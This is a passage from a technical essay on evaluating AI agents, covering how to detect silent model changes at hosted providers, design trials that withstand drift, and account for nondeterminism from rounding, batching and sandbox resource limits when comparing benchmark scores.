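Hourly monitoring with full replies is expensive, but the newer methods need only one token. Log-probability tracking sends the single letter "x" and records the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, the method averages each token's log probability over many requests, then compares the averages from two periods. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that the fluctuation mainly affects probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

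Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return these probabilities. The 2026 method, B3IT, works without them by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting (temperature) at zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which only one token appears.

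B3IT checks for changes in a model using prompts for which two output tokens are about equally likely. To find these prompts, it sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. It collects 50 reference samples for each of five such prompts, and three new samples for each at every later check. If the two tokens remain equally likely, a prompt gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so a single prompt would often raise a false alarm. The probability that all five do so by chance is about 0.1%, if the samples are independent.

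Both groups tested their methods on small open-weight models with deliberate, often tiny, changes. The accuracy figures below give the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Score on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
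| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT figures come from a larger version of the benchmark, so its comparison with the other rows is only approximate.

Hourly checks need a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% significance level they would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token the model produces is then invisible. The same problem would arise with any frontier model whose provider hides its reasoning.

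### What an alarm leaves open

Many of the changes these tests detect may not affect a capability score, because the tests are so sensitive. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, and it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. When Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their coding accuracy, the correlation was only moderate (R² = 0.39).

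An evaluator also needs to know how much the replies vary within a single day. Zhu and Zhang repeated identical requests and found about the same agreement within a day (0.805) as across days (0.800). Comparing only the two dates would therefore have made ordinary variation look like drift.

Faults that affect few requests are much harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of test requests needed as

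m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q),

where ε is the share of requests that reach the wrong model, q is the chance that such a request gives it away, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. With δ = 5% and an assumed q of 20%, a fault affecting 16% of requests takes about 94 test requests to find, and one affecting 0.8% takes about 1,900. Even that is optimistic, because identical configurations also differ by chance. In the study's control, two runs of the same 16-bit model gave apparent signs of substitution in up to 3% of requests, which would bury a fault as rare as Anthropic's was in early August.

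Conclusive evidence would have to come from the provider. Cryptographic methods can prove that a given model produced a given reply, but Chauvin and colleagues (2025) report that one such proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster method, TOPLOC, still needs the provider's cooperation.

### Arm A in week one, arm B in week two

Since evaluators can't prevent drift, they should plan trials so that it does little damage. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a network filter lowers an agent's score. Arm A has open access and arm B has the filter. The filter really costs 4 points, but over the weekend between the two weeks the provider makes a change that lowers every score by 6 points. These are the results, in percent, under two schedules:

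| Schedule | Arm | Week one | Week two | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weeks | A | 70 | – | 70 |
| Separate weeks | B | – | 60 | 60 |
| Interleaved | A | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| Interleaved | B | 66 | 60 | 63 |

With separate weeks, the filter seems to cost 10 points. If the provider's change had raised scores by 6 points instead, arm B would have scored 72, and the filter would have seemed to help. With the interleaved schedule, the difference is 4 points. In general,

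measured cost = true cost + drop × (b − a),

where a and b are the shares of each arm's runs that took place after the change. Interleaving makes these shares almost equal, whenever the change happens.

The harness should run each task under both conditions close together in time and choose at random which goes first. Zhu and Zhang balanced the order of their paired requests this way, with 748 pairs in each order. The evaluator should also assign tasks to weeks at random. Otherwise, scores might fall under both conditions only because the second week's tasks were harder.

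Interleaving doesn't help if the change affects only one arm. For example, an update to the provider's web search could alter the open condition but not the filtered one. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the gap between the arms from week to week. In the table, the gap is 4 points in both weeks. A comparison of two models from different providers is more exposed to this problem, because either provider can make a change that affects only its own model.

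### Sentinel tasks and records

A sentinel task is one that the evaluator repeats throughout a trial to check whether the model's performance has changed. The set of tasks, the harness and the settings must all stay fixed. Sentinel scores are closer to what the evaluator wants to measure than the probability of a single token is, but they are noisy. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), seven runs of one unchanged agent passed between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, and two consecutive runs scored 116 and 109. A similar fall in a sentinel score would be almost no evidence that the provider had changed the model.

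If the agent passes each of fifty sentinel tasks half the time, the difference in score between two single runs of the set has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so only a change of around 20 points would stand out. The evaluator should therefore run the set several times on the first day to learn its normal range. The sentinels can usefully be combined with a token test, which can run every hour and trigger more sentinel runs when it detects a possible change. Because the sentinels are real tasks, they are also harder for a provider to recognise as monitoring than the token test's stream of requests containing only "x".

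Good records let an evaluator reassess old results when a provider discloses a fault later. For each request, the harness should save:

- the model name it asked for and the one in the response;
- the date and time, with the time zone;
- the platform that served the request, such as Anthropic's own service or Amazon Bedrock;
- the reasoning effort and other settings, including any the evaluator left at their defaults;
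- the request ID, the fingerprint and any other metadata in the response.

As with the provider's terms, it helps to keep a dated copy of the changelog and retirement policy.

### Running the weights locally

When an evaluator runs downloadable weights locally, the provider has no part in the trial. The evaluator can confirm that the file is the same each time by computing its hash, a short value that in practice changes if even one byte of the file does. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that compares a model file's size and hash with stored values and refuses to start if either differs. The program can also check the software that runs the model in the same way.

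A matching hash doesn't establish who published the file or whether the stored value was correct. Fisa also notes that someone could replace the file after the check but before the software loads it, which is a reason to keep the file on read-only storage.

The weights are only part of the configuration. *The Moving Target* (2026), which compares trust-related scores across generations of open models, specifies the exact revision of the weights for each measurement, along with their 4-bit format, the rule for choosing tokens, the maximum reply length, the conversation template and the rule for reading answers. Changing any of the other settings could change the score without changing the hash of the original weights. Even when all of them are fixed, a local model's replies can vary when the server is busy.

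Local results don't always carry over to hosted copies of the same weights, as the 11 deviating Llama endpoints show, and evaluators can't run closed models locally. But a local model can still serve as a control in a hosted trial if it runs the same sentinel tasks through the same harness. If both models' scores fall in the same week, the evaluator should first suspect the sandbox, the tasks or the grader. If only the hosted model's score falls by more than its normal variation, a change at the provider is the more likely explanation.

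## Whether a run can be repeated with the same result

An agent can pass the Tutanota task on one run and fail it on another, even when the evaluator keeps the weights, serving software and sandbox unchanged. Whether the first result counts as "reproducible" depends on how the evaluator defines the term.

### Three meanings of reproducible

The calculation of pass rates is the easiest part to reproduce. *DreamBench-SWE* records each session's prompt, repository state, tool calls, command output, agent changes and outcome. Singh bases the main conclusions only on the output of a fixed analysis program. Anyone with the records and the program should get the same pass rates without running a model. Repeating the calculation can expose an error in the statistics, but it can't show what the agent would do in another run.

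Repeatability can mean strictly that a new run produces exactly the same text, or more loosely that new runs have about the same pass rate, even if every transcript is different. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) call identical output "bitwise determinism" and a stable spread of outputs "distributional reproducibility". Identical text helps an engineer replay a fault, but people comparing agents by score mostly need a stable pass rate.

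A later study by Singh shows how much a rerun can differ from a recalculation. It retested two of the original memory systems, again with 180 attempts each. Word-for-word storage fell from 89 passes to 82, and Singh's own system fell from 95 to 83. Recalculating from the original study's stored records would still give 89 and 95. Singh registered the later study separately and left the original findings unchanged, in effect treating a live rerun as a new experiment. That is the right approach, because something other than chance may have changed between the two studies.

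### How a model picks a token, and how a computer rounds

A model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5, they are 88% and 12%. At zero, the software simply takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

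At temperatures above zero, sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator to choose each token. The generator's starting value, or seed, determines all its later numbers, so the same seed should produce the same text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that this works only if the weights, the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the numerical environment are also the same.

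The numerical environment matters because computers round. Models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
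- If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The order of addition therefore changes the answer. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but the order can still change other sums.

A rounding error usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy answers to the same question that diverged this way. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two runs chose different words and generated every later token from different preceding text.

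### How other people's requests change the answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for these differences is mostly wrong for language models. The explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers in a varying order because its cores finish in an unpredictable order. But if a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers.

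A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests keeps changing. The size of the batch affects how the server does the arithmetic. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers in one sum. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine their partial results, which adds the same numbers in a different order.

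An evaluator's result can depend on how busy the server was, even though no text passes between customers' requests. On a hosted service, the evaluator can neither see nor control the server's load.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the variation must have arisen later, since 992 replies were still identical at that point.

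The researchers then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, with batch-invariant versions, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new kernels divide each sum the same way whatever the batch size. For attention, the calculation that relates a token to earlier ones, they fix the size of the pieces rather than their number. For example, they always divide 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

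The Feynman experiment used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often replies to other prompts would diverge. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through a smaller Qwen model in several batch sizes. In the first test, a batch of eight changed the reply at token 58. Verma then repeated the test five times and got the same reply every time, so batch size evidently changes replies only some of the time.

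### Twelve configurations of the same model

Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect scores. They ran each of four small models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The temperature was zero, so the models made no random choices. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

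| Model | Test | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 4.60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 0 |

The 9-point figure is large, but it amounts to fewer than three problems because AIME 2024 has only 30. The same model's score varied by about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chances to reach a near tie. The length of their replies also varied, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens on AIME.

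Fu and colleagues support the explanation about length. They found that token probabilities fluctuate by similar amounts in every model they tested, and infer that models will be less affected if they write shorter replies or predict each token with higher probability. Both studies tested small models that answered questions without tools, so the exact figures may not apply to large coding agents.

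The text of a model's answers can change without changing its score much. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 school mathematics problems, using two attention implementations that are mathematically equivalent. Switching between them changed the text of 55% of the answers, but accuracy moved only from 90.2% to 92.6%, a net change of six problems. Repeated runs with the same implementation changed the text of fewer than 1% of the answers. Evaluators who run a model locally should therefore record the attention implementation, along with the weights and the engine version.

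### What deterministic serving costs

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a program for serving models, took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention step, still 62% longer than the standard version. The researchers had put little effort into making the deterministic version fast.

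LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a rival to vLLM, that builds on the same work. By 2026, according to Joshi and colleagues, both programs had reduced the slowdown from deterministic mode, but it was still noticeable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a throughput loss of roughly 33%. At that rate, a ten-hour trial would take about 15 hours, although the loss presumably depends on the model, the hardware and the load.

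For an evaluator with downloadable weights, this may be a reasonable trade-off for being able to replay a run. A different GPU or software version can still change the arithmetic, so the evaluator has to keep the hardware and software the same as well as turn on the deterministic mode.

Evaluators who test hosted models don't have this option. Didenko and colleagues report that hosted services currently don't guarantee identical output, and they quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Changes to the served model can also change the output.

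### How one token changes an agent's path

A changed token that might affect only the wording of a chatbot's reply can change an agent's next command. The result of that command goes into the next prompt, so a small difference can grow from one step to the next, as Hydari and Iqbal explain.

Two runs with the same prompt could end differently because of one token. Suppose the agent on the Tutanota task is almost equally likely to start by searching for the name of the error type or by opening the file that handles credentials. The search lists every place that uses the error, so the agent may notice a second function that needs changing. If it opens the credentials file instead, it may fix only the function it finds there and fail a hidden test.

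Even a small chance of divergence adds up over a long run. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of producing a different action, the chance that two runs diverge somewhere is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Many runs that take different paths will still end with the same result, because an agent can recover from a poor choice by running the project's tests.

The sandbox also makes runs differ. A command may time out in one run and finish in another, or its output may contain the current time. Hydari and Iqbal suggest recording the tools' outputs and playing them back. This removes variation from the tools, but only while the agent issues the same commands, because a new command has no recorded output.

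Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They collected 60,000 runs of individual tasks with three models and two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

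### Memory, time and processor limits

Two sandboxes with the same files and network policy can also give different scores because one has more memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit.

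The unlimited setting scored 6 points higher than the strictest. The extra resources seem to have had two effects:

| Change in limits | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amounts to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times as much to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

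Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes. Container software has separate settings for the memory it guarantees and the limit at which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the same value, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. Reducing these crashes hardly changed the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway.

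Above a certain level, extra resources let the agent solve tasks in ways that were impossible before. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some models first install a large set of Python libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which model looks better, and readers can't see this if the evaluator reports only the score.

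The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times at each setting, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and suggests treating leaderboard differences below 3 points sceptically unless the setups match.

Time limits can have a similar effect, because slower replies from the model service leave an agent with fewer steps before its time runs out. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but did not measure this formally. Running a trial at several times of day and on several days would help average out such effects.

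Repeating a trial does not remove the effect of a fixed limit. If every run has too little memory for the task, twenty runs will produce very similar scores, all lower than they would be with more memory.

Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks count. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. An agent that scored 70% on the 477 would score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it could solve.

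### Is 118 different from 125?

Suppose an evaluator runs the same agent twice on a benchmark of 180 tasks, and it passes 118 (65.6%) in one run and 125 (69.4%) in the other. On a leaderboard, this difference could look like an improvement from one model to another.

To see how much the total could vary by chance, assume that 40 of the tasks are coin flips, which the agent passes half the time, and that it always passes or always fails the other 140. The coin flips are the only source of variation. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

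√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 tasks.

The difference between two runs varies more, because both totals vary. Its standard deviation is

√(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5 tasks.

A gap of 7 is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is unremarkable because two identical agents would differ by at least that much roughly 15% of the time.

The number 40 is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. With only ten coin-flip tasks, the standard deviation of the difference would be 2.2, and a gap of 7 would be surprising. Fortunately, an evaluator who has the result of each task doesn't have to guess. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the chance that two runs disagree on it is 2p(1 − p), which is also that task's contribution to the variance of the difference. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore approximately

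√(number of tasks whose result changed).

If 40 tasks are each as likely to pass as fail, about 20 results should change between two runs. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is about the square root of that number, or 4.5 tasks. When Liu and Han repeated 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, between 28 and 34 results changed, so the standard deviation would be between 5 and 6 tasks, or a little over 1 percentage point.

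The rule assumes that task results vary independently within a run. A slow model service or an overloaded machine can lower many results at once, which makes the true variation larger than the rule predicts. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which may partly reflect such shared effects. If 500 tasks varied independently, about 225 of them would need even odds of passing to produce that deviation, with the rest giving the same result every time. That seems like a lot.

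### Which error answers which question

The 180 tasks are themselves a selection. Another 180 tasks of the same kind might happen to be easier or harder, and repeating the original ones can't show by how much. At the average pass rate of 67.5%, the usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.675 × 0.325 / 180) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

This is larger than the run-to-run variation, which in the same example is 3.2 tasks, or 1.8 points. The two figures answer different questions:

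| Question | What varies | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Would the agent get the same score on these 180 tasks again? | The agent's choices | 1.8 points for one run; 2.5 for the difference between two |
| How well would it do on other tasks of this kind? | The tasks and the agent's choices | 3.5 points |
| Would it do better with more memory? | The setup | None; the evaluator has to test both settings |

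An evaluator who wants to know whether a new prompt helps on these particular tasks should use the run-to-run error. Running each version nine times reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 4.5 tasks to 1.5, so a real difference of three tasks would start to be detectable.

The 3.5-point error applies to claims about bug fixing in general. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 3.0 points, because the tasks would stay the same. To reduce it further, the evaluator would need more tasks. Even then, the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work the claim is about, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

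Evaluators sometimes make the error look smaller by counting every attempt as a separate task. Two runs of 180 tasks would then count as 360 results, with an apparent standard error of 2.5 points. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller, who warns against this because answers to the same question aren't independent. The evaluator should average the attempts at each task, then calculate the error from the 180 averages.

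### Why temperature zero does not solve this

Setting the temperature to zero stops random sampling, but batching, timeouts and memory limits can still change the result. Even if an evaluator could remove those effects too, a single run at temperature zero would give a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

Miller, whom Didenko and colleagues quote, argues that a lower temperature may only move variance from the runs to the tasks. A simple case shows how. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and its chance of choosing the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer has two parts:

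- 1/6 from random choices, which shrinks if the evaluator repeats each question;
- 1/12 from differences between the questions, which doesn't.

At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the random variation within each question but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce any of it.

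Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average score. A model that gives the right answer a 60% chance on every question would score about 60% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. The higher score is correct for somebody who will use the model at temperature 0, but it doesn't show how uncertain the model was.

Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic inference as a goal. They report that models that look perfectly reliable in a single deterministic test often fail when someone rewords the prompt, and that such tests also miss rare harmful replies. This is a good reason not to rely on one greedy answer, but a weaker argument against batch-invariant kernels, because these don't require temperature zero. An evaluator with local weights can use them to run a task with twenty different seeds, measure how much the results vary, and still replay the model's side of any run.

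When there is enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average accuracy, average reply length and error bars. For evaluators who can do only one greedy run, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic, or a version that saves memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Either option makes the result easier to repeat, but one run still can't show whether the agent passes the Tutanota task every time or only half the time.
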